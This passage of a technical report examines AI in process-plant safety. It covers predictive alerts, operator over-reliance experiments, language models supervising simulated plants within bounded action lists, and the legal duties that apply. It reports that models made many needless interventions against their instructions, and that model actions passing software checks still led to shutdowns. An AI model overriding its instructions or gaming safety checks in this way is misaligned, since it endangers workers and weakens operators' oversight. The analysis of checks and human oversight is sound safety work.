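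A plant needs to know the shortest warning the model gave for each type of fault, because an average can hide faults that get no useful warning. A supplier might report an average warning of two hours, for example, but that figure could combine many slow faults with a few fast ones that the model caught too late. The plant should compare the shortest warning with the ordinary alarm for the same fault. If that alarm would sound just as early, the alert adds to the operators' workload without giving them more time to respond.

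The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need ten minutes on average to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. Walking to the sight glass alone can take that long, so the plant should time the whole response with the people and equipment it will use.

### Why the alert earns no separate credit

In the LOPA example, the tower's accident frequency was ten times the company's limit, so it needed one more layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10. A predictive alert appears to be a cheap way to get it:

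0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

This calculation is wrong because the alarm and the alert both depend on the same operator. Suppose that in half of the operator's failures, the operator simply missed the alarm. An alert could help there, and say it does so nine times in ten. In the other half, the operator is handling another emergency or has decided that the tower can't be filling, and a second message makes no difference. The operator then fails 5.5% of the time:

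0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.055

The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.01, or 0.000055 a year. That is an improvement, but it is still more than five times the company's limit.

A shared sensor makes the problem worse, as it did for the ordinary alarm. An alert based on the flow meters would still work if the level transmitter stuck, but the level control and the alarm must not depend on those meters.

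HSE's British guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, says that an alarm function counted as protection against major accidents should include the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to act. If the function reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, it needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm. Above ten, it counts as a safety instrumented system, and the standard for those systems applies. A company that claimed a factor of 100 for the tower's alarm and alert together would have to meet that standard.

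Before claiming separate credit for an alert, the company would have to show that the alert shares no sensor, logic or display with the alarm, and that someone else responds to it. Another member of the shift wouldn't be enough, because Bridges and colleagues count a shift crew only once in a scenario. A remote monitoring centre might qualify if its staff could stop the feed themselves. The company would also need to know how often the alert fails to appear, how often people respond correctly in time, and how it will retest both after each change to the model.

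Measuring how well operators respond to alerts takes more drills than most sites run. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than 1 time in 10, a site needs 29 successful drills in a row. The drills should be unannounced, since people who know they are being tested are likely to do better than usual. Improving the automatic shutdown may be cheaper than running this many drills.

The alert can also create risk. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out that a wrong or late response by an operator can trigger an incident, so a LOPA may have to include the operator as a cause as well as a safeguard. If operators cut the tower's feed after 1 in 20 of the 88 false alerts, they would interrupt the process needlessly about four times a year. Each interruption could lead to a restart, when incidents are more likely.

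### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The most relevant experiments on operators come from the EU-funded Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC) project. Its researchers built a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. An AI system detected a fault early, described the likely consequences and listed the recovery steps, including the value to set on a controller.

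*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest analysis. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and the analysis covers 87 of them. Of the four groups, the first had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had the AI. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI.

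Each person handled three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor. The operator couldn't repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a colleague in the plant fixed it.

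The project measured how long people took to make their first control change:

| Fault | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The differences for the first two faults are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference for the third could be. Timing started when the fault began, and the AI could warn people before the alarm sounded. Some of the gain therefore came from starting earlier, and is weak evidence that people diagnosed the fault any faster. The earlier start is still a benefit, because predictive alerts are meant to provide it.

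Amazu and colleagues found that the AI group also recovered faster and had fewer alarms in the two simpler scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The rate of errors, such as letting the plant reach a shutdown, didn't differ significantly in any of the three scenarios. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

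Prioritising the alarms may have done more for safety than the AI did. In the flood scenario, the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group without them. This result is tentative because the analysis includes nearly 100 statistical tests, and about five would look significant by chance. Still, a plant with a badly organised alarm list has good reason to fix it before buying predictive models.

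### Faster, but less aware

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 of the participants, some with AI and some without. Averaged over the three scenarios, the plant's recovery was about the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. They reported a lower workload, although the project's statistical tests showed a clear difference only in frustration.

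People with the AI also understood the situation less well. The detailed results show that they scored lower when observers asked them during each scenario what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected next. The abstract, however, reports increased awareness. On a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the people who understood less were apparently unaware of it.

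According to *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the AI group in this comparison was asked about the AI's suggestions, while the others were asked about the alarms. The AI group's first question also came as early as the second minute, compared with around the sixth for many of the others. This is a flaw in the comparison, because people who get a harder question sooner may score worse even if they understand just as much.

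The same paper describes problems during the sessions. Several people didn't notice the AI's suggestion straight away, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. One person pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

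Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear-industry experiment with 32 graduate students, in which software that helped identify the right procedure reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Together with the CISC results, this is fair evidence that good advice helps trained people deal with a fault they are expecting. CISC participants knew that something would go wrong within 15 to 18 minutes, whereas a real operator may wait years for a fault. The researchers also treated the AI's recommended values as the best available, so the experiment didn't test what people do when the advice is wrong.

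### When the advice is wrong

Experiments outside control rooms have tested this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed more of the correct advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%). The richer interfaces made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at recognising its errors.

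Explanations can have the same effect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. An alert that explains its reasoning may therefore persuade the operator without helping them check it. Showing the two flows and the running total is safer because the operator can compare them with other instruments.

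*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance also grows with repeated use, even when sessions are short and spread over a long period. People relied on the AI sensibly in easy decisions and far too much in difficult ones. Pilots in the same research programme said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they wouldn't check every recommendation either. Many plant operators would probably say the same, which would be understandable with a dozen alerts a day.

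None of these experiments involved predictive alerts in a plant, and the error rates are very different. People tend to agree with an adviser that is right three times out of four, but they learn to dismiss alerts that are false 49 times out of 50. Researchers call relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". As a plant removes false alerts, the danger shifts from disuse to misuse. Operators come to trust the alerts, and then assume that the tower is fine when there is no alert. The model in the example misses a tenth of real precursors, or one every five years.

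### Relying on people to step in

Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, has seen companies neglect these limits. Its *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports that many companies rely on a constant human presence to monitor an AI system and intervene if it fails. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer there, says research shows that people have limited ability to monitor automation without losing track of the situation, and that their ability to intervene declines over time. She adds that many digitalisation projects do not adequately address overtrust.

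Havtil also found that companies often assess each AI system separately, without considering how several will work together. A console could therefore end up with fifty models that each passed their own review. Havtil based this finding on its contact with companies as their regulator, and does not say how many it applies to.

There is also little accident experience to learn from. According to the interview, which draws on a June 2025 conference paper, nobody had yet developed criteria for reporting AI incidents, companies had reported none to Havtil, and nobody had investigated one. Without such criteria, an operator's decision to ignore a correct alert would probably be recorded as an ordinary human error.

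Britain has begun research on the same question. HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals in process industries and critical infrastructure to describe how they use AI in safety decisions. The ten-minute anonymous survey closed on 17 April 2026, and respondents could volunteer for interviews. It is part of ThinkSHARP, a project on "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving mental work to a tool. HSE lists the project among its work for 2026/27, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. A survey can show how people think AI has affected their judgement, but the CISC questionnaires suggest that people may not notice when they understand less. Measuring the effect would require testing people with and without the tool.

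### What makes oversight workable

The operator must have the authority to cut the tower's feed without asking anyone, and must know that managers will accept a stoppage that turns out to be unnecessary. In the CISC experiment, some participants failed to call the supervisor when the third scenario required it, so a response that depends on a phone call can fail even if the alert is right. Managers can support the operator's authority by reviewing false alerts as faults in the model and not counting the lost production against the shift.

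Operators need time to respond to alerts. The company sets a maximum number of alerts per console, counting all its AI systems together, and removes a model or raises its threshold when the total exceeds that limit. During an upset, the console can hold back alerts about slow wear. The plant also needs enough staff for someone to be free to visit the sight glass. If one operator runs three units, a 30-minute check on one leaves the other two with less attention.

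The independent instrument that operators use to confirm the level must also work during start-up. The alert should use the same equipment names and units as the procedure and link to it, so that operators don't have to reconcile two sets of instructions as the CISC participants did.

The *Lessons Learnt* paper by Amazu and colleagues recommends hiding the AI's suggestions at first and letting operators choose when to view them. This should keep operators thinking, but delaying a predictive alert would waste the time it is meant to provide. A reasonable compromise is to show the forecast and the readings at once, keep the suggested diagnosis behind a button, and leave the instruction to cut the feed by the deadline visible throughout. Nobody in the CISC project tested this arrangement.

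**Practice without the AI.** Real events are too rare to keep operators skilled. If five crews share the tower's 1.8 true alerts a year, each crew gets one about every three years. ITEA's *RESOPS*, a research project on control rooms, starts from the concern that automation leaves operators to face rare, serious events without recent hands-on experience. HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* reports that respondents to HSE's survey of AI uses also named loss of skill as a risk.

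Each crew can practice responding to an overfill on a simulator several times a year. The alert is correct in some sessions, false in others, and missing in the rest. The trainer scores operators on acting on correct alerts as well as on catching errors, because someone who rejects every alert would catch all the false ones. Starting before the plant installs the AI, the trainer also records how long each crew takes to find the overfill without it. If that time grows from year to year, the operators are losing the skill that the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) depends on, and the company can no longer assume that they will fail only 1 time in 10.

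## Letting AI recommend or make control changes

A predictive alert warns the operator that the tower is filling, while a recommendation proposes a change, such as lowering the feed from 100 to 85 m³/h. As long as an operator must approve and enter the change, a person still decides what happens to the plant. The next step is to let the system make the change itself, within limits that engineers set.

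In recent research designs, the AI chooses from a fixed list of actions. Many of these are changes to setpoints, the target values that ordinary controllers maintain by moving valves. Depending on the design, the AI may also start a standby pump, switch on a prepared control loop or run a prepared procedure. It can't alter trip settings or the shutdown logic.

An AI with this much authority can start an accident as well as prevent one, so the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has to include it as a cause. In the tower example, level control fails 0.1 times a year and the accident frequency is 0.0001 a year. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 changes a year and 1 in 10,000 of them starts an overfill. That adds another 0.1 overfills a year for the other layers to stop, and doubles the accident frequency to 0.0002. If the operator also relies on the same AI for the diagnosis, and so misses every overfill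 that the AI causes, those overfills alone lead to:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year

The total is then 0.0011 a year, 11 times the original figure.

### A language model above ordinary controllers

Khalid Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, tested this arrangement in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (August 2026). The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant that researchers also use to test fault detectors. The AI was a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

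The model ran whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It received a summary of the plant's measurements, trends and distance from each limit, with a forecast of the next six hours if nobody acted. It then returned one diagnosis and one action. The permitted actions were:

- adjusting any of nine setpoints, such as the production rate or reactor pressure, within fixed bounds
- switching on control loops that engineers had already prepared, which either correct the mix of reactants or cut production as the reactor nears its pressure limit
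- running one of four audited procedures, such as cutting production by 25%
- doing nothing, or shutting the plant down in an orderly way

Software checked every proposal before it took effect. A static check confirmed that the action was on the list and within its bounds, that the step was not too large, and that it did not come too soon after the last one.

For setpoint changes and loop switches, the software then copied the exact state of the plant and ran two six-hour simulations, one with the action and one without. It rejected an action that would cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, or that would bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected an action that took the reactor within 25 kPa of its pressure limit or 3°C of its temperature limit, if doing nothing would leave more room. Liquid levels had no such margin, so the software blocked a change in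 level only if it predicted a shutdown. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. If the software rejected the revision too, the plant carried on unchanged.

### Few shutdowns, many needless changes

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with different measurement noise, which gave 39 matched runs of 48 hours for every configuration. In 15 runs, the right response was to do nothing. In another 15, the basic controllers alone would let the plant shut down. The other nine required a different product mix that the basic controllers couldn't reach.

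| Who supervised the plant | Shutdowns in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Average output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (basic controllers only) | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional advanced control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed alarm-response rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
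| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The main model prevented all 15 shutdowns, but so did full conventional control, which produced 12% more and never intervened needlessly. Comparing the AI with basic controllers overstates its benefit, because the AI could switch on the same prepared loops that full conventional control uses from the start. In a separate test without language models, switching on the loops that protect the pressure limit was enough to keep the plant running in every scenario of all five reported kinds of disturbance. A plant whose advanced loops are out of service should therefore repair them before buying an AI to supervise the basic ones.

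Together, the four model configurations intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention. Their instructions were to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and they had a forecast of what would happen without intervention. Only one of the 40 interventions led to a shutdown, but all of them adjusted a plant that was already recovering.

The models were much better than the fixed rules at finding the cause of a disturbance. The main model's final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 of 39 for the rules. But the model's first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, so an operator who acted on it immediately would usually have been responding to the wrong fault.

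The model's performance also depended heavily on what the summary contained. An early version listed the target for the product mix next to the measured value but didn't give the difference. In one scenario, the model did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points.

### How acceptable actions add up to a shutdown

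Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a shutdown. In the first, Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the problem was the mix of reactants, and it switched on the right loops too late. In the second, GLM-5.2 took five actions in response to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. In the third, GLM-5.2 identified the right cause, then changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that hadn't happened.

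The liquid level in the stripper, a vessel near the end of the process, triggered all three shutdowns. The paper is inconsistent about how many actions the checks rejected. One passage reports no rejections in these runs, while another counts two simulation vetoes in the first run. In both accounts, every action that reached the plant had passed the checks.

For example, suppose the tower's drain valve is already fully open, so any extra feed stays in the tower, which has 50 m³ of free space. The software simulates each change for six hours.

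1. The AI raises the feed by 4 m³/h. Over six hours that adds 24 m³, so the change passes.
2. Four hours later, 16 m³ has collected. The AI raises the feed by another 1 m³/h. The next six hours would add 30 m³, for a total of 46 m³, so this change passes too.
3. Two hours after that, 26 m³ has collected. At 5 m³/h, the remaining 24 m³ will fill in under five hours.

The simulation now predicts an overfill whether or not the AI acts, so a check using a rule like Alhazmi's would block only actions that make matters worse and would let irrelevant changes through. Cutting the feed would still easily save the tower, but the check can only reject proposals, so it can't make the AI propose that.

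In the Tennessee Eastman runs, the actions made the amount of liquid in connected vessels swing slowly, and the shutdowns came 11.6 to 22 hours into the run. GLM-5.2 took its five needless actions between hours 4 and 9.6, and the plant shut down at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last one. Even a perfect six-hour simulation of that last action would have ended before the shutdown.

An operator who approves recommendations one at a time can miss the same problem. Each of the five changes might look sensible, and the shutdown might not come until the next crew's shift. The operator should instead approve a short plan that shows all the intended steps and the predicted levels for at least the next day. The plan also needs a cap on the total change from the original setpoint and a stopping point. On the tower, the AI could be required to stop and call the operator if the measured contents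 differ from the prediction by more than 5 m³.

Alhazmi recommends similar safeguards. Software should block any change when the forecast without that change is acceptable, and a model should keep its diagnosis unless new measurements contradict it. If the plant stops following the prediction, control should pass to an operator or to fixed logic that moves the plant to a safe holding state. However, in a small pilot on four scenarios, a strict rule against unnecessary action reduced the share of time the AI ran without handing over control from 100% to 41%.

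### A perfect copy of the plant

Alhazmi's simulator was given the exact starting values of all 50 quantities that describe the simulated plant, as well as which disturbance was active. In a real plant, the software has only noisy measurements, some of them wrong, and gets no notice when a feed changes. At Texas City, even a flawless simulator would have predicted plenty of room for more feed if it had started from the false level reading.

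Alhazmi deliberately chose the perfect copy so that any failure would come from the AI's decisions or the design of the checks. The three shutdowns are therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but the many successful runs are weaker evidence that the system would work in a plant.

The model could also use this simulator before proposing anything, so the check mostly repeated a test the model could already run. When Alhazmi removed both checks, the main model still completed all 39 runs. Checks can still be useful, since a different model or a worse simulator could produce proposals that need blocking. But if the AI and the check use the same simulator, both are subject to its errors.

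### Comparing the checks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares five ways of checking an AI's proposals on a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Without AI, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with each check. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers tried it with two procedures for diagnosing faults and triggering decisions.

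| Check | GPT-5 nano, first procedure | GPT-5 nano, second procedure | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a valid command | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| A second AI call as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

No check was best throughout. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The models were also small, and larger models might need the checks less. Still, using a model to judge its own output looks like a poor safeguard, because the second call can repeat the first one's mistake.

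*ADMITBench* (2026) sets out an approach in which written rules require the AI to cite plant measurements, name the hazard and follow the prescribed procedure. The AI's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. The paper argues that even a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the proposed action is authorised, follows procedure or will physically work. Such rules can stop an AI from exceeding its authority, but predicting the effects of an authorised action requires a simulation.

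An AI's action can make a fault worse if its effect isn't predicted first. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking, and the AI lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no AI intervened. Cutting production can also go wrong, even though it sounds cautious. In another scenario, repeated cuts combined with pressure changes ended with the same drum running empty, after the original fault had gone.

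In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The best response in those scenarios is to call for help or shut down, so an AI system needs a way to hand over to an operator, and its evaluation must not penalise it for doing so.

The researchers paused the simulated plant while the AI was deciding. With a simulation check, Mistral took an average of 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, per decision on their hardware. The fastest single fault stopped the plant about seven minutes after the fault began, so in a running plant a decision that slow would probably have come too late.

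Even a well-checked AI can perform worse than conventional control. In Rosenthal's (2026) *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a language model set purity targets for a simulated column every five minutes. When the column had to move to new targets away from its usual operating conditions, the AI's accumulated error was at most about a third of that of model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a mathematical model. But the AI's error was about ten times that of model predictive control when the column had to hold steady against disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends conventional control by default, with an AI only where the plant needs a new plan.

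Rosenthal's check simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and tested it against nine limits. Of its 590 interventions in one test, 534 occurred where the normal purity target was the same as a safety limit. The slightest deviation from the target then broke the limit, so at one operating point the check blocked even reasonable proposals. Engineers have to leave room between the targets and the limits, or operators will want to switch the check off.

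### What suppliers have put into plants

Language models have controlled real equipment mostly on a small scale. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a model that adjusted the power of two laboratory heaters. Claims about full-size plants come mainly from suppliers and their customers.

Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition on 9 June as a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions". It had demonstrated the system at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. Honeywell reports that in several pilots the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms.

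Borouge announced the trial results in January, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). It described the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are projections, and the announcement gives no count of shutdowns, wrong recommendations or operator overrides.

Honeywell's staff have explained some of what the system may do without approval. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives one example of automatic action, which is replacing the value from a drifting sensor with a calculated one. Colin Hams, the product's manager, adds that the AI doesn't invent responses while the plant is running, because the plant's experts verify each one beforehand. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026),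 Honeywell's Graeme Laycock describes a system that makes changes after the user approves them and that the user can pause. Neither article nor Honeywell's release lists every permitted action or identifies which changes the system made without approval at Ruwais. On this evidence, Experion Cognition is mostly an assistant with some automatic functions, and the phrase "autonomous control room" overstates its autonomy.

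If the tower's level transmitter drifts, replacing its reading with a value calculated from the flow meters could keep the level under control. But the level controller would then depend on the same meters as the predictive alert, and one faulty meter could cause errors in both. The calculated value should expire after a set time and never feed the alarm or the shutdown.

Hams also cites work with three energy companies. He credits alarm guidance at Chevron with faster responses, and predictive alerts at TotalEnergies with avoiding delayed shutdowns of a refinery unit. He reports that a trial at ADNOC Gas showed potential to reduce downtime. He gives no figures for any of these results and was speaking at Honeywell's own user conference.

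Yokogawa has gone further towards direct control. Its AI agents run the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, as Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions.

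Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity. These savings are believable for an optimiser, but they don't measure safety. Using less amine and steam may also leave less margin when the incoming gas contains more acid gas than usual, so a plant should track how close it runs to its limits as well as what it saves.

Suppliers at a June 2026 panel discussion agreed that AI would not replace process control systems, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *The evolving role of AI in process industries* (2026). They thought the Middle East was furthest along, while North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

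### More autonomy, or better assistance?

Supporters of autonomy point to the limits of human operators. Hams argues that operators can supervise hundreds of variables during steady operation but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset, when manual interventions may rise from a few an hour to hundreds. He also expects about 40% of the industrial workforce to retire within ten years. Honeywell claims its system helps less experienced operators run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran.

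The retirement argument is weaker than it looks because Honeywell's method needs experienced people to verify the responses. A plant would have to complete this verification before those people leave and repeat it whenever the process changes.

Arunthavanathan, Khan and colleagues made the best-known case for assistance in a 2024 journal article, where they asked whether plants should rely on AI alone or on "intelligence augmentation", in which AI supports human decisions. AIChE's *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024) summarises the difficulties with AI alone: people can't see how it reaches its decisions, it adapts poorly, and small disturbances can upset it. Texas A&M University (2024), where several of the researchers work, adds that people can weigh broader considerations, including ethical and social ones. The newsletter article *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* also warns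 that an AI in online control may act faster than operators can adapt.

The point about adapting applies less to newer models, since Alhazmi's model found causes that fixed rules missed. Engineers can also limit an AI's actions without understanding how it makes decisions, although all three shutdowns Alhazmi reports happened within such limits.

An operator and the AI assisting them can disagree. Wen and Khan (2024), in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, study what happens when a person and an AI differ in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. On the tower, an operator might trust the level reading while the AI relies on the flow meters, and someone has to resolve the disagreement before the tower fills. Operators may also start approving recommendations out of habit, because people are poor at monitoring automation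 that is usually right.

The time available for a decision should settle most of this dispute. Alhazmi's main model made about 2.5 changes in 48 hours, or one every 19 hours. In the upset the study describes most fully, the reactor took about four hours to reach its pressure limit. An operator could have reviewed every change, so there was little to gain from letting the model act alone. When a plant has only minutes, a language model may be too slow, and a simple automatic shutdown is easier to test and more dependable.

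That leaves a fairly narrow role for unapproved changes: frequent, small adjustments such as Yokogawa's agents probably make, where nobody could review each one. People then have to approve the limits instead. For the tower, they might look like this:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Adjust the feed by up to 2%, and no more than 5% in total from the approved setpoint | The AI, during steady running only; the operator can stop it at any time |
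| Make a larger feed change, or change the heating or the level setpoint | The operator, after seeing the whole plan and the predicted level for the next day |
| Replace the level reading with a calculated value | The operator, for one hour at most and for the control loop only |
| Change an alarm limit or trip setting, or bypass the shutdown | Never the AI; people use the site's formal procedures |

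## Legal duties and technical standards

Suppose the AI raises the tower's feed within its limits, the operator approves a further increase the AI recommends, and the tower overfills. The company running the plant will normally have to answer for the accident, because safety laws place duties on employers and operating companies. The supplier may also have duties under product law, and the company may be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract, but the company still has to answer to the regulator.

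In Britain, prosecutors can also charge individual managers and employees. The case against an operator who approved a bad recommendation would depend partly on what the company had provided, such as an independent level reading, time to check the recommendation and the authority to refuse it.

Regulators publish advice as well as rules, and suppliers often quote both as if they had the same force:

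| Place | Binding law | Guidance, or not yet law |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Petroleum safety regulations | The regulator's letter of May 2025 on applying them to AI |
| Britain | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the regulations on major accident hazards | HSE's statement on AI |
| United States | The process safety management rule and the Risk Management Program rule | A 2026 proposal to amend the second of these |
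| European Union | The AI Act, from the date each part applies | The European Commission's guidelines on the Act |
| International | Nothing by itself | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, unless a law, permit or contract requires them |

### Norway's letter to the companies

Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* is a letter dated 21 May 2025 to operators, rig owners and onshore petroleum facilities. It sets out existing binding regulations and offers examples, as guidance, of how companies might apply them to AI, but it creates no new duties. The regulations mostly specify the result a company must achieve without prescribing the technology, so Havtil considers them equally applicable to AI.

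AI that forms part of a barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, integrity and independence as any other part. Emergency shutdown systems must work independently of other systems, even if a company builds AI into them. On a tower like the one in the example, an AI that adjusts the feed therefore couldn't share its sensors or logic with the shutdown system.

New technology must also pass qualification, which means testing it against criteria that represent the conditions of use. For AI, Havtil expects the criteria to cover failures and accident situations as well as normal operation, so testing a detector only on steady running would not be enough. The company must also hold documentation of the system's data, training, testing and validation, and make it available to the authorities. This applies to purchased systems too, so before signing the contract, a buyer needs the supplier's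 agreement to disclose this material.

Havtil also applies the rules on staffing, drills and maintenance to AI. The company must have enough competent people to monitor and control the plant at all times, which is difficult to reconcile with the regulator's finding that people monitor automation poorly. As part of its maintenance programme, the company must check the model for failure modes and biases, much as it checks for sticking valves.

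The call for caution is based on a binding rule that a company must choose a solution that reduces uncertainty when it knows too little about how a solution affects safety. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, explain that Norwegian petroleum regulation has since 2015 defined risk as the consequences of an activity *with associated uncertainty*. They object to the narrower practice of considering only probabilities and consequences, because it assumes a stable, well-known process with a useful record of past incidents.

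The difference could determine which safeguard the company buys for the tower. A calculation might give a second high-level switch and an AI alert the same 1 in 10 chance of failing, but the company may have twenty years of test records for the switch and only a supplier's demonstration for the alert. On the Norwegian view, the risks differ even though the numbers match, and the switch is the better choice until the alert has a comparable record.

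Caution can do harm if it keeps out a tool that would have prevented an accident. Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a major operating company, who thinks the biggest risk with AI is not using it. The rule also requires companies to choose the solution with the best overall results unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction, so in principle good evidence for an AI detector could oblige a company to install one.

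Many companies don't seem to know the rules well. In audits and meetings, Lootz and colleagues, who are regulators, met developers and managers who were unfamiliar with the duty to qualify new technology before using it. Projects often left out safety delegates (the employees' elected safety representatives) and involved users late or only in planning for normal operation. The regulators also met AI developers who understood major accidents well, but they don't say how many people were in either group.

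### Britain's goal-setting law

British law is similar but less detailed. HSE states that the 1974 Act applies to AI because the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A company must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under that test, a company has to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

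Companies have a legal duty to assess and reduce the risk. HSE has explained how that duty applies to AI, but its explanation is not itself law, and it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for a predictive alert or how many rows of an AI-drafted HAZOP someone has to check. A company has to make and justify these decisions itself, and it will probably find out whether they were good enough only during an inspection or after an accident.

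HSE's work plan for 2026/27 includes new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, and work with the government's product safety office on a review that covers AI. HSE also plans to consult on changing the regulations that require employers to report injuries and dangerous occurrences, but doesn't say whether the changes would cover AI. Adding a question to the reporting form about whether software had advised the people involved would be an easy way to start collecting accident data that regulators now lack.

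HSE wants AI risk to eventually stop being novel, so that companies manage it like any other risk. That aim is sensible for an AI that reads documents, but it will take longer to reach for one that changes setpoints, because companies have little operating history to compare it with.

### Can an AI-drafted study comply in the United States?

American rules are more specific about who does what. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which requires a qualified team to perform the hazard study. The eCFR text, current to 13 August 2026, doesn't mention AI in its provisions on hazard studies, procedures and changes.

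A study that starts from an AI draft can probably comply if the team does the analysis. The rule doesn't forbid a team from using software to prepare or check its work. But a company that generated a worksheet and circulated it for signatures would have trouble showing that a team had performed the study. This interpretation is based on the rule's wording, and OSHA or a court could disagree.

The rule requires a team to carry out the study and to update it every five years, whichever method the company uses. This would apply even if a supplier successfully argued that its software is an "appropriate equivalent methodology", which the rule accepts alongside HAZOP and the other named methods.

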